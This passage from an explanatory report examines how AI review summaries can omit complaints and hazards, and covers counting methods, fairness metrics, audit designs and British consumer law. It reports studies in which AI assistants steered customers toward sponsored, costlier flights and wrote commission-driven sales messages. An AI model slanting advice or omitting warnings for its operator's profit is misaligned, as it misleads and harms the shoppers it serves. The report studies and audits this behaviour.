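The first two items matter even if the operator has nothing to hide. In one of Nayeem and Rafiei's comparisons, the software left out a hotel's oldest reviews when there were more than a model could take in at once, and a reader of the summary would have no way of knowing that.

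Some of this is already official advice in Britain. The government's guidance for review sites, *Reviews* (2025), advises them to explain how they collect and check reviews, avoid outdated ones, and prominently disclose any commercial relationship with the businesses they list. It doesn't mention AI summaries or recommend stating how many reviewers make each point.

### An evidence report for the kettle

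With some invented details, the report for our kettle might read:

> This summary is based on 1,000 of the 1,012 written reviews posted from March 2024 to November 2026. Reviewers said the kettle boils fast (600), pours well (350) and is good value (300). They complained that it is noisy (120) and that the lid sticks (75). On safety, reviewers reported that the plug overheats (5). We left out 12 suspected fakes and 240 star ratings without text. The maker of this kettle advertises with us. You can tap any number to read those reviews, or the ones that disagree.

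The counts add up to more than 1,000 because one review can make several points. The plug is listed separately because its count of 5 would come last in a single ranking, after the sticking lid, and look negligible.

Reviewer counts would protect sellers too. If Amazon's summary of reviews for the Penn tennis balls had included the fact that only seven reviewers complained about the smell, few shoppers would have worried.

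The layout of a summary can mislead readers if it doesn't say how many reviewers made each point. The guidelines for the shopping assistant in *Flippi* (2025) suggest up to three sentences on positive or neutral points and a brief mention of up to two negative ones. The summary for a kettle that half its buyers hate could therefore have much the same layout as the summary for one that nearly everybody likes.

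### How software counts opinions

One way to produce the counts is *key point analysis*, which matches reviews to short statements, called key points, and counts the matches. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2021), in *Every Bite Is an Experience*, adapted it to Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants. It works roughly like this:

1. A program picks out short, clear sentences from the reviews, such as "Rooms had a foul odor", as candidate key points.
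2. Another program compares each review sentence with the candidates and assigns it to the closest one, if the match is good enough.
3. The software ranks the candidates by their number of matches and merges those that are nearly the same.
4. For each remaining key point, it reports the share of reviews with at least one matching sentence.

The 2021 version handles praise and complaints separately. An earlier version, described in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020), didn't, and its most common mistake with reviews was to match a comment to a key point of the opposite sentiment. Such mistakes were rare in the 2021 version.

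Bar-Haim and colleagues show the results for a hotel with 2,662 reviews. The most common praise, for helpful and friendly staff, appears in 8.6% of them. Complaints about the staff are spread over several lines, including poor customer service (9.8%), rude employees (3.2%) and unhelpful staff (2.6%). The total for those three could be from 9.8% to 15.6%, depending on how many reviews appear on more than one line. Splitting a complaint this way makes it look less common, even if all three figures are right.

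To measure accuracy, the researchers set the software to match about 80% of reviews to at least one key point, then had judges check a sample of the matches. A match counted as correct only if at least 85% of the judges agreed that it was. Of the sampled matches, 77% for hotels and 83% for restaurants met this standard.

A count can be right even when many of the matches are wrong. Suppose the software finds 92 of the 120 reviews that call our kettle noisy, and mistakenly adds 28 others. Its count of 120 is correct, but a reader who taps the number will find that nearly a quarter of the reviews don't mention noise.

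Errors distort small counts more than large ones. Five stray matches would double the figure for the plug. But somebody at the shop can check a small count by reading the ten reviews, which takes a few minutes. For the noise, it would be more honest to give a rounded figure such as "about 120" than an exact one.

The software can also miss a hazard that isn't on its list of key points. Bar-Haim and colleagues used 24,000 reviews to draw up one list for all hotels, which makes hotels easy to compare. A list for kettles would surely include noise, but might not include a plug that overheats on a single model. An operator could add hazards by hand. The researchers also edited their lists by hand, which took about an hour for each type of business.

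### Should the language model do the counting?

Language models have improved the matching. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompted Aspect Key Point Analysis for Quantitative Review Summarization*, used them to work out what each comment is about and whether it is positive, and then to write a key point for each group of similar comments. Judges accepted 95% of the matches, compared with 66% for the 2021 method in the same test. (They needed only 60% agreement to accept a match, so the 95% isn't comparable with Bar-Haim and colleagues' own figures.)

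A method can make few wrong matches and still miss many reviews. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QQSUM*, tested several ways of answering shoppers' questions with counts taken from Amazon reviews:

| Method | Matches that were correct | Matching comments found | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, counting as it writes | 75% | 20% | 16.6 |
| The 2024 method | 76% | 52% | 6.7 |
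| QQSUM, which groups comments before writing | 69% | 87% | 4.2 |

An error of 4.2 may still be serious, because the average key point in the training data had only about six matching comments, though the counts in the test may have been higher. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the matches, and its judgments agreed only moderately well with people's.

The human ratings of the text in the 2025 paper are another reason for caution. Its scores for four systems match, to the last decimal place, those the 2024 paper gives for four different systems, so at least one of those tables is presumably a mistake. The counting results come from a separate table.

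Other research also suggests that operators shouldn't ask a model to count as it writes. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) found that numerical errors rose in every type of model it tested once the input exceeded 500 texts, and our kettle has twice that many reviews. A model may also repeat a number suggested to it. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one language error in a passage when it had no hint, but reported six, most of them invented, when the prompt suggested that number. Similarly, a prompt that refers to "the few complaints" might lead a model to report only a few, even if the reviews contain many.

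Models can also split one opinion into several. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) asked 12 models how many distinct opinions a text contained. On the 47 texts that no model counted correctly, 71.5% of the wrong answers were too high. If a model treated "noisy", "loud" and "wakes the baby" as separate complaints with 40 reviews each, noise would rank below the sticking lid even though it is the most common complaint about the kettle.

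It is better to combine the opinions first and use the model only to put the result into words. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tried this on film reviews, where critics openly disagreed about some aspect of roughly 40% of the films. Some strong models, such as GPT-5, handled the disagreements reasonably well while writing, but smaller ones did much worse. Combining the opinions beforehand made the results more consistent across models, which matters for shops because they often use small, cheap models. *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (Li, Lau and colleagues) points out that working in separate steps also leaves a record of the opinions that people can inspect.

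### Does "many" mean many?

Summaries often use words such as "many" and "some" where an evidence report would give numbers, and models don't always choose the right word. Bražinskas and colleagues noticed that their summariser had trouble with phrases like "some users", especially for complaints that only a few people had made. In an example from *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett, 2022), one guest said a hotel's location wasn't the best, and the model attributed this view to "a few reviewers".

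The same researchers rated whether summaries correctly showed which of two opposing views was more popular. Their GPT-3.5 systems scored between 2.89 and 2.99 out of 3. Even an old model's summaries therefore nearly always identified the larger side, though they could still misstate the size of the minority.

Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, measures the share of reviews that back each statement. In its simplest form, the *prevalence* of a statement *y* is:

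$$\text{prevalence}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C(x_i, y)$$

Here *m* is the number of reviews, and *C* is one if review *x<sub>i</sub>* implies the statement and zero otherwise. "Boils fast" scores 0.6 for our kettle, and "the plug overheats" scores 0.005. The full version gives no credit for repeating a point or for a trivial statement such as "It is a shoe", which any buyer's review would support.

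Malon applied the measure to summaries of eight Amazon reviews each. People were evidently not very good at reporting widely shared opinions either, even with so few reviews to read. Their summaries averaged between 0.22 and 0.24, so fewer than two of the eight reviews supported a typical sentence. Sentences picked at random from the reviews scored almost as well, at 0.18 to 0.19, while a program that looked for widely shared opinions scored 0.47.

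The measure gives the real share, but it can't show whether "many" describes that share fairly unless the operator gives each word a fixed meaning. The operator could, for example, reserve "most" for more than half of the reviews, "many" for at least a fifth and "some" for at least a twentieth, and use "a few" for anything less. "Many call it good value" would then pass, at 30%, while "some" would fail for the smell of the tennis balls. But "a few mention that the plug runs warm" would also pass, because the rule checks only the quantity word and the misleading word is "warm".

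### What shopping sites show

Of the sites whose displays researchers and journalists have described, Amazon comes closest to reporting its evidence. Its summaries have had topic buttons since launch, when Amazon gave the example of a shopper who taps "ease of use" to see the reviews that mention it. Zhai and Ching's product-page data also include the number of reviews mentioning each keyword.

There would be no button for the kettle's plug, though, because too few reviews mention it.

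Tripadvisor links its summaries to quotations, but its one-word verdicts are less informative than a count, because "Immaculate" reads the same whether 55% or 95% of guests thought the hotel was clean.

ChatGPT offers even less assurance, because OpenAI doesn't verify the reviews. Neither Amazon nor Tripadvisor is known to tell shoppers how many reviews its software left out of a particular summary. The descriptions of these displays date from 2023 to 2026, and companies change their pages often, so some details may be out of date.

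### Do readers look at the evidence?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Some were shown citations to relevant web pages, and others were shown random links taken from other people's questions.

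People checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so even fewer can have read the source. But 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once, including 58% of those who saw five per answer and 25% of those who saw one.

Citations also raised trust. The average rating was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random. That would be a problem for evidence reports, because a shop could win trust with links that don't support its claims.

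The evidence for that claim is thin. In Ding and colleagues' regression, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. The net gain of about 0.13 points could easily be luck. When people had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). The results therefore suggest that irrelevant links add much less trust than relevant ones, and possibly none.

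People who had checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot any less on later questions. If shoppers behave the same way, a site would lose little by attaching poor evidence to its summaries. But the participants were asking general questions with no money at stake, so shoppers may be more careful.

Few readers check the evidence behind a summary, which is a good reason to put the most important counts in the summary itself, as in "Five report that the plug overheated." Links can still be useful even if very few people follow them, because everyone who looks at the kettle sees the same summary. If one reader in a thousand opens the plug reviews and complains to the shop or a newspaper, other shoppers may benefit. This wouldn't work as well for a chatbot that writes a new answer for each shopper, since nobody else sees that answer.

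Nobody seems to have tested a full evidence report beside a product summary. In a simple experiment, researchers would show some shoppers the selectively framed kettle summary alone and others the same summary with the report above, then count how many in each group bought the kettle.

### An honest report on hand-picked reviews

An operator can also publish an accurate summary of a misleading set of reviews. Suppose all five plug reports date from last winter. The shop could summarise only the 400 reviews posted since then, and every count and link would be correct.

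Giving the total number of reviews makes selective use of them harder to hide. A reader who sees "Based on 400 of 1,012 reviews" can at least ask what happened to the other 612. It would help more to require the shop to use the same review period for every product and announce it in advance, so that it can't choose dates that favor a particular product.

When there are too many reviews to read, the operator can use a sampling method that doesn't favour either side. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) sort texts by features such as sentiment and topic, then sample from each group. This keeps the sample from being mostly praise by accident. The method wouldn't reliably include the plug hazard unless hazards were one of the groups, and an operator could still decide how many reviews to take from each.

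Readers can also compare the report with the star ratings on the same page. If a fifth of buyers gave the kettle one or two stars but the report lists hardly any complaints, something is wrong. But this comparison wouldn't reveal that five complaints about the plug were missing.

None of this works if the shop deletes the five reviews and lists them as suspected fakes. The report would then show 17 suspected fakes left out instead of 12, and a shopper would have no reason to doubt it.

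## How can systematic omissions be detected?

The best way to detect systematic omissions is to compare many summaries with the reviews behind them, because a single summary is weak evidence. If a kettle's summary leaves out reviewers' complaints about noise, the shop may be hiding them, or the summariser may have run out of room.

Suppose a summariser omits every common complaint from 15% of its summaries, for reasons unrelated to money. It would not be unusual for one advertised kettle to have such a summary. But if the shop advertises 200 products, we would expect about 30 of these summaries, and rarely more than 40 by chance, so 60 would need an explanation other than chance.

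### What to count

An auditor can extend coverage, which we calculated for single summaries of the kettle, to a whole shop:

$$\text{coverage}_k = \frac{\text{opinions of type } k \text{ that the summaries express}}{\text{opinions of type } k \text{ in the reviews}}$$

Here *k* stands for compliments, complaints or safety evidence. Compliments are usually more common than complaints, so a fair comparison would use compliments and complaints made by similar numbers of buyers.

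Another measure is the *complaint-share gap*, which is the percentage of reviews that are complaints minus the percentage of the summary's words that are about complaints. A fifth of the kettle's reviews are complaints, so the selectively framed summary, which mentions none, has a gap of 20 percentage points. Half the words in the representative summary are about the noise and the lid, so its gap is −30 points. The representative summary is further from zero because it states the proportion of complaints ("about one in five") rather than matching it in word count. The gap is therefore a poor score for a single summary, though it can still reveal a difference between two large groups of products.

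Hazards need a measure of their own:

$$\text{hazard miss rate} = \frac{\text{known hazards missing from the summaries}}{\text{known hazards in the sources}}$$

Hazards need to be counted separately from common complaints, because an overall average can hide their omission. If 200 products had a total of 600 common complaints and five hazards, a summariser that reported every complaint and no hazards would still cover 99% of the problems.

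### How researchers score fairness

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, proposed two measures that compare each group's share of the summary with its share of the source. The *binary unfair rate* is the proportion of summaries in which any group gets less than 80% of its share. The *unfair error rate* shows how large the shortfalls are:

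$$\text{UER} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\max\left(0,\; p_x(v_k) - p_y(v_k)\right)$$

Here *r* is the number of groups, *p<sub>x</sub>(v<sub>k</sub>)* is group *k*'s share of the source text and *p<sub>y</sub>(v<sub>k</sub>)* is its share of the summary.

About 75% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair by the binary measure. Summaries written by people scored worse than GPT-3.5's on two of the three versions of the measure. But the test was strict, because each summary covered eight reviews, sorted into five groups by star rating, and failed if any one group was underrepresented. On Yelp reviews, sorted into only three groups by sentiment, 39% of GPT-4's summaries were unfair.

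These measures also have the same problem with proportions as the complaint-share gap. If the kettle's reviews are all about the same length, the selectively framed summary has an unfair error rate of 0.10, and the representative one has a rate of 0.15.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, avoid this by asking how many reviews back each statement, not how much space each group gets. Their measure for a single summary is *Equal Coverage*:

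$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,p(d,s) - p(d,s \mid a=k)\,\right|$$

*p(d,s)* is the probability that a randomly chosen review supports a randomly chosen statement in the summary, and *p(d,s | a=k)* is that probability for reviews with sentiment *k*. *K* is the number of sentiments, and a lower score indicates greater fairness.

We can try this on the kettle with the counts from our evidence report, assuming that all the praise comes from the 800 pleased buyers. In the selectively framed summary, an average of 52% of pleased buyers and none of the others support each statement, which gives a score of 0.26. In the representative summary, the averages are 30% and 24%, which gives a score of 0.03. So Equal Coverage ranks the two summaries correctly. But adding a mention of the plug to the representative summary barely changes its score, so the measure wouldn't help anyone find a missing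 hazard.

*Coverage Parity* looks for a pattern across many summaries. For each review, it takes the difference between that review's chance of backing a statement and the average chance for its product. It then averages these differences for each sentiment over the whole collection:

$$CP = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\mathbb{E}(C_k)\,\right|$$

Here *C<sub>k</sub>* is the set of differences for reviews with sentiment *k*, and 𝔼 means the average. If half the summaries favour praise and half favour complaints, the differences cancel out and the score is close to zero, but if nearly all favour praise, the score stays high.

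Li and colleagues tested 13 models on sets of Amazon reviews, chosen so that negative, neutral and positive reviews dominated equally often. Across all the sets, most models gave too much weight to negative reviews. But when the researchers looked at each type of set separately, nearly all the models favoured whichever sentiment was in the majority. In mostly positive sets, for example, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Haiku under-represented the negative reviews. Most products on Amazon have mostly positive reviews, so the result for those sets is probably a better guide to what shoppers get than the overall result.

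Li and colleagues' measure relies on another program to decide whether a review supports a statement, and they had no suitable data for checking that program's accuracy on reviews. But when their measure and the older approach disagreed about a summary, human judges agreed with their measure in 17 of 25 cases.

A developer can also use these scores to train a fairer summariser. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, removed a small share of the reviews with one sentiment, compared the resulting summaries, and trained models to prefer the fairest. This cut Llama 3.1's Coverage Parity score on Amazon reviews by more than three quarters. An auditor should then use a different measure, because a model can learn to do well on the one it trained on. (The researchers did ask people as well, who judged their method fairer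 than standard training in 18 of 30 pairs and less fair in nine.)

### Comparing promoted products with the rest

None of these scores shows whether an omission is related to money. The simplest way to investigate is to compare what summaries leave out about products the shop promotes with what they leave out about products it doesn't.

Suppose an auditor picks 200 promoted products and 200 others, each with at least one complaint made by at least 5% of its reviewers. Among the promoted products, 60 have summaries that mention none of these complaints, compared with 30 among the others.

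The rates are 30% and 15%, a difference of 15 percentage points. The uncertainty comes from the usual formula for two proportions:

$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.08$$

The 95% interval runs from roughly 7 to 23 points. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the shop may still have done nothing wrong.

Shops tend to promote products that people like, and those have fewer complaints for a summariser to pick up. Here is how that alone could produce the auditor's result:

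| Reviewers with complaints | Promoted products missing complaints | Other products missing complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 56 of 160 (35%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| More than 10% | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| All products | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

Within each row, the summariser treats promoted and unpromoted products identically. The overall gap appears only because most promoted products have few complaints. An auditor should therefore compare products with similar complaint rates, as well as similar prices, ages and numbers of reviews.

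Some differences are harder to match. Sellers who pay for promotion may also be more likely to buy fake reviews, which would crowd genuine complaints out of the summary. Models also favour some brands over others. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that AI assistants favoured American brands in categories such as hotel chains, electric cars and running shoes, whatever kind of customer was asking. If a shop mostly promotes famous American brands, this preference could be mistaken for commercial slant.

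Confounding can also hide a slant. A shop might promote kettles that aren't selling because buyers keep complaining about them. A fair summariser would then mention complaints more often for promoted kettles than for other kettles, so equal rates would be suspicious.

The cleanest solution is to choose the promoted products at random, as Salvi and colleagues did in their bookshop, because any systematic difference must then come from the promotion. A shop could randomly promote some of 400 eligible products, but an outsider can't.

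### Changing only the commercial tie

An auditor with access to the summariser can avoid most of these problems by running it twice on the same reviews and informing the model in only one run that the shop earns extra commission on the product. Since the product and its reviews are the same in both runs, they can't explain a difference between the summaries.

Suppose the auditor does this for 200 products, with these results:

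| | Complaints present without the tie | Complaints missing without the tie |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaints present with the tie** | 130 | 10 |
| **Complaints missing with the tie** | 40 | 20 |

Complaints are missing from 60 summaries with the tie and 30 without it, the same totals as before. The useful comparison is between the 40 products whose summaries omit complaints only with the tie and the ten whose summaries omit them only without it. If the tie made no difference, those 50 products should split about evenly, and a split of 40 to ten would happen by chance in far fewer than one in a thousand audits. The 95% interval is also a little narrower, at about 8 to 22 points.

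A language model can write a different summary each time, which is probably why ten products showed the opposite pattern. Running the neutral version twice would show how much the text varies without a commercial tie.

Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, used a paired design to test AI travel agents. A small model, told that bookings earned commission, wrote sales messages, and other models played the travellers. One simulated traveller's acceptance rate was 7.7 percentage points higher after the sales message than after a plain list of facts about the same trip. Liu suggests a company could include a figure like this in a compliance report.

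Commission may not account for the whole 7.7 points. The comparison text was a fixed template, so the two messages differed in style as well as in commercial motive, and ordinary friendly prose might have persuaded more travellers than a list of facts. Liu also chose borderline offers, where a small push could change the decision, so the figure would probably be lower for typical bookings. The gap was 3.5 points with a second simulated traveller, and was significant only in a larger follow-up.

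An audit's result also depends on which part of the commercial tie the auditor changes. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated an experiment in which a travel assistant chooses between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at about half the price. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations by five percentage points or less. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. An audit that varied only the commission rate would have found almost no effect, even though the assistant often recommended the more expensive flight. If the test customers for one version had been richer than those for the other, the audit would have found a large effect unrelated to commission.

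GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials with the operator's standard prompt, and in 26% when the prompt also told it to act only in the customer's interest. A shop could run the same comparison on its own summaries by adding a line such as "Write only for the buyer's benefit" to its prompt. If many complaints reappeared, the shop would know that its usual instructions were suppressing them.

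### Planting a hazard

Shi and colleagues point out that omission is hard to test for because someone has to specify what the text should have included. An auditor can avoid this problem by adding a complaint or hazard to the test data, because the summary should then mention it.

An auditor could copy the 1,000 reviews of a safe kettle, replace five with reports of an overheating plug, and run the summariser on the copy. If the summary doesn't mention the overheating, the auditor can try ten reports, then 20, then 50, until it does. This would show how many reports of a dangerous plug it takes for the summary to mention it.

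The test also needs a comparison, because a summariser that omits five plug reports may omit anything that only five people mention. The auditor should therefore plant five reviews that mention something pleasant, such as a free descaling kit. If the kit appears in the summary and the plug doesn't, rarity can't be the reason for the omission.

The plug reports should vary in wording and star rating, because a summariser might detect "fire hazard" in a one-star review but miss "too hot to touch" in a four-star one. The test should also be repeated on many products, because even if the warning appeared in the summary in 100 out of 100 tests, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

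Auditors have to plant fake hazard reports in a private copy of the data, because posting them on a real shopping page would mislead buyers and harm the seller. Outsiders therefore need the operator's help to run this test. But the operator shouldn't know in advance which products the auditor will use, or it could fix only those summaries.

### When the judge is wrong

Reading 400 summaries and thousands of reviews takes people a long time, so auditors often use another language model as the judge, but different models can disagree a great deal. When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 replies, the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model.

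The judges agreed fairly well on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight when the customer had asked for a different one. They agreed much less on whether the reply concealed the sponsorship. One judge found concealment in 5% of cases, and the other two found it in about a third. An auditor will therefore get more reliable answers by asking whether a summary mentions that the plug overheats than by asking whether the summary is misleading.

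Faults in the software around the judge can be even worse. In an early version of their experiment, Maier and colleagues set the judge's word limit too low. The judge used all its words on reasoning and returned no verdict, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. The program kept running, and nothing in the output showed the fault.

Random mistakes usually make a real slant look smaller. Suppose the true omission rates in our audit are 30% and 15%. If the judge catches 90% of the omissions and wrongly flags 10% of the summaries that mention a complaint, it will report 34% and 22%, shrinking the gap from 15 points to 12. Mistakes that fall mainly on one group are more dangerous. If promoted products have longer summaries and the judge often overlooks complaints in long texts, the audit could show a large gap where none exists.

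People can correct for the judges' errors by checking a sample of their labels. Pastorino and Moosavi found that an expert agreed with 77.8% of their judges' "framed" labels and considered 16.3% of the summaries labelled "not framed" to be framed. They therefore counted each summary labelled "framed" as 0.778 of a framed summary, and each one labelled "not framed" as 0.163. Applying these weights to both groups in our audit would shrink the gap from 15 points to about nine, regardless of the true gap. An auditor should instead have people check a separate sample from each group.

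### Systems that keep changing

An audit only shows how a system behaved on the day of the test. In the original flight experiment, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option about 71% of the time, but Maier and colleagues later measured 45%. They think this is most likely because OpenAI had changed the model offered under that name. An operator can also change a system's instructions, its filters or the number of reviews it samples without telling anyone.

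Auditors can repeat the same tests every week or month and save each summary with its date and the reviews that were on the page. If complaints suddenly become rarer in summaries but not in reviews, the operator has probably changed something. The operator can help by publishing a new version number with each change.

Chatbots' answers to the same question vary even from one hour to the next. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each in September 2026. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, only about 18% of the products it named appeared in both answers, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures are underestimates, because a phone whose name was written in two ways counted as two phones. Still, if a chatbot leaves out a particular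 product or complaint once, that is almost no evidence that it will do so again.

The same audit found that ChatGPT used phrases of personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The audit didn't test whether any of the three favoured advertisers or left out complaints.

### Can software spot the advertising?

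*Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) describes programs that detect adverts a language model has written into an answer. Researchers collected answers from two AI search engines, had GPT-4 insert adverts into copies, and trained the programs to distinguish the copies from the originals. The programs did this very well, but an advertiser who knew about them could change its style to avoid detection.

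In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on adverts that models wrote in four styles, from openly emotional to covert and factual. The best detector, which labels each word as part of an advert or not, found about 99% or more of the adverts in every style. Simpler programs, which would run more easily on a phone, found 81% to 91% of the familiar kind but only 43% to 55% of the covert ones.

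The best detector's results are impressive, though researchers inserted all the adverts, so real ones may be harder to find. The bigger problem is that the detectors look for added text. Like a fact-checker, they have nothing to catch in a summary that leaves out the plug, or in the flat descriptions of rival books that Salvi and colleagues' chatbots wrote. A detector could therefore help when a chatbot slips a brand name into its answer, but it is unsuited to finding omissions.

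A shopper can check a chatbot's advice by asking it to compare the options before recommending one. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message for the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten models, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Some of that drop must come from asking for the cheapest flight, since the sponsored one always cost more. Still, if a chatbot's advice changes completely when someone first asks for a table of pros and cons, its original answer should be examined more closely. Shoppers can't run this check on a fixed summary above the reviews.

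### What outsiders can't see

The operator can run every test in this section, while an outsider can run only some of them:

| What an audit needs | Operator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| The summaries shoppers saw | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes, by visiting the pages |
| Reviews that the software filtered out | Yes | Only if they are still on the page |
| Instructions to the model | Yes | No |
| Which products earn the shop more | Yes | Only those labelled as sponsored |
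| Running the summariser on altered reviews | Yes | No |

The fourth row weakens even the simple comparison of promoted and unpromoted products. A shop may earn its best margins on kettles that carry no "Sponsored" label. An outsider would wrongly count those kettles as unpromoted, and the measured gap would shrink.

Many researchers send questions directly to a model through a developer connection called an API because it is convenient, but the API isn't a reliable substitute for what shoppers see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the ordinary chatbot and then, a fraction of a second later, to the API. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their cited websites, and the two versions of Gemini shared 15%. The chatbot and the API may have used different models, which is hard to rule out because the ordinary ChatGPT page didn't show which model was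 answering.

Unlike the page, the API showed that ChatGPT's search returned about 37 web pages per question, but the answer cited only about three. An auditor could check whether the uncited pages contained more complaints than the cited ones, although an uncited page may still have influenced the answer.

Outsiders may soon get better access to at least one system. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. EU rules on independent audits and researchers' access to data therefore apply to it, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out. An audit of omissions would benefit most from access to the system's instructions, the list of commercial ties, and a private copy of the system in which auditors could plant hazards.

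Even full access may not show whether an omission was deliberate. *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of AI models that advise executives, gives an example of a model whose recorded reasoning mentions that the chief executive's bonus depends on the decision. The paper warns that leaving something in the reasoning out of a shorter final explanation doesn't establish deliberate concealment. The same applies to a summariser whose records mention the plug. A paired test can show that the commercial tie causes the summariser to omit the warning, but to find out whether anyone at the shop wanted that, an investigator would have to look at what its staff wrote and what they did once they knew about the omission.

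## Who is legally answerable for a slanted summary?

The operator is usually answerable, because it publishes the summary. But no court or regulator appears to have ruled on an AI summary that was true in every sentence and left out the complaints, so the answer has to come from general laws on reviews, adverts and products. Britain's laws fit best.

### Britain's ban on misleading review information

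Since 6 April 2025, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has banned traders from publishing "consumer review information" in a misleading way. The term covers anything derived from or influenced by reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the ban, and its guidance for businesses, *Fake reviews* (2025), lists "overall summaries" as an example of this information.

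The banned practice is among those listed as unfair in all circumstances, so the CMA doesn't have to show that a misleading summary was likely to change anyone's decision, as it would for most other unfair practices.

The Act gives three examples of misleading publication: holding back negative reviews while publishing positive ones, giving positive reviews more prominence, and leaving out relevant circumstances, such as a payment to the reviewer. The first two also apply in reverse, so a summary that gave too much weight to seven complaints about smelly tennis balls could break the law.

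The praise-only summary of our kettle leaves out 195 buyers who complain about the noise or the lid. In its guidance, the CMA warns against highlighting positive reviews that don't reflect "the experience being reported by reviewers overall". The shop could answer that 80% of reviewers are pleased, that every complaint is still on the page, and that the Act's examples concern reviews, not summaries of them. The last point is weak, because the examples aren't exhaustive and the ban lists review information separately from reviews. The other two are stronger, but a summary presented as the customers' view is probably still misleading if it omits the complaints of a fifth of them.

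The plug is harder to fit under this ban, because a summary that reflected reviewers' overall experience would leave it out too.

### The general rules cover the plug better

Other sections of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* cover misleading practices in general. Under these sections, a presentation can deceive even if all the information in it is true. A trader can also break the law by omitting information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. In both cases, the practice must be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

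This is close to our earlier test, where we add the missing fact back and ask whether the buyer might choose differently. The number of reviewers who mention a fact doesn't decide whether it passes. Five reports of an overheating plug would probably pass, but a few reports of dented boxes probably wouldn't.

These general rules also apply to summaries of a manufacturer's description, which the ban on misleading review information covers only if reviews influenced the text.

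An operator can cite limits on space and any steps it took to provide the information another way. Tripadvisor's argument that users can click through to the quotations would help somewhat here. But providing information in a way the consumer is unlikely to see also counts as omitting it, and few shoppers would look for the plug reports.

### What publishers have to do

British law also requires publishers to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to keep false or misleading review information off their sites. According to the CMA, every publisher needs a published policy and an assessment of the risks. If there is a risk, the publisher also needs ways to detect, investigate and correct problems, and should check regularly that these work. Serious risks call for more extensive measures, and a lack of money or staff is no excuse. This seems to favour a separate check for hazards, although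 the CMA doesn't suggest one.

The guidance names AI-generated review summaries only once, in the requirement that a publisher who finds a fake review remove it and correct any rating, ranking or AI summary it affected.

An operator could easily break this rule by accident. For example, a British shop might wait for enough new reviews before rewriting a summary, as Wayfair's system does. If the shop deleted 100 paid reviews of a kettle, praise from those reviews could stay in the summary for months.

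The guidance is less clear about reviews that an operator publishes but doesn't summarise. The CMA says publishers shouldn't stop people from reviewing a product merely because it was a gift. Amazon's summaries use only reviews from verified purchases, so a gift recipient's warning can appear on the page without affecting the summary. The CMA doesn't discuss whether that is acceptable.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what a customer-facing AI agent does, just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. They should avoid misleading customers through the agent's omissions, check its work regularly and fix problems quickly. A service that compares deals should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. These disclosures resemble parts of the evidence report we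 drew up for the kettle. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but it shows how the regulator reads the law.

The regulator takes the same view of personal assistants. When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that Meta had made its terms fairer after discussions with the CMA, which would closely review how Muse works in practice.

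### Five investigations, none about a summary

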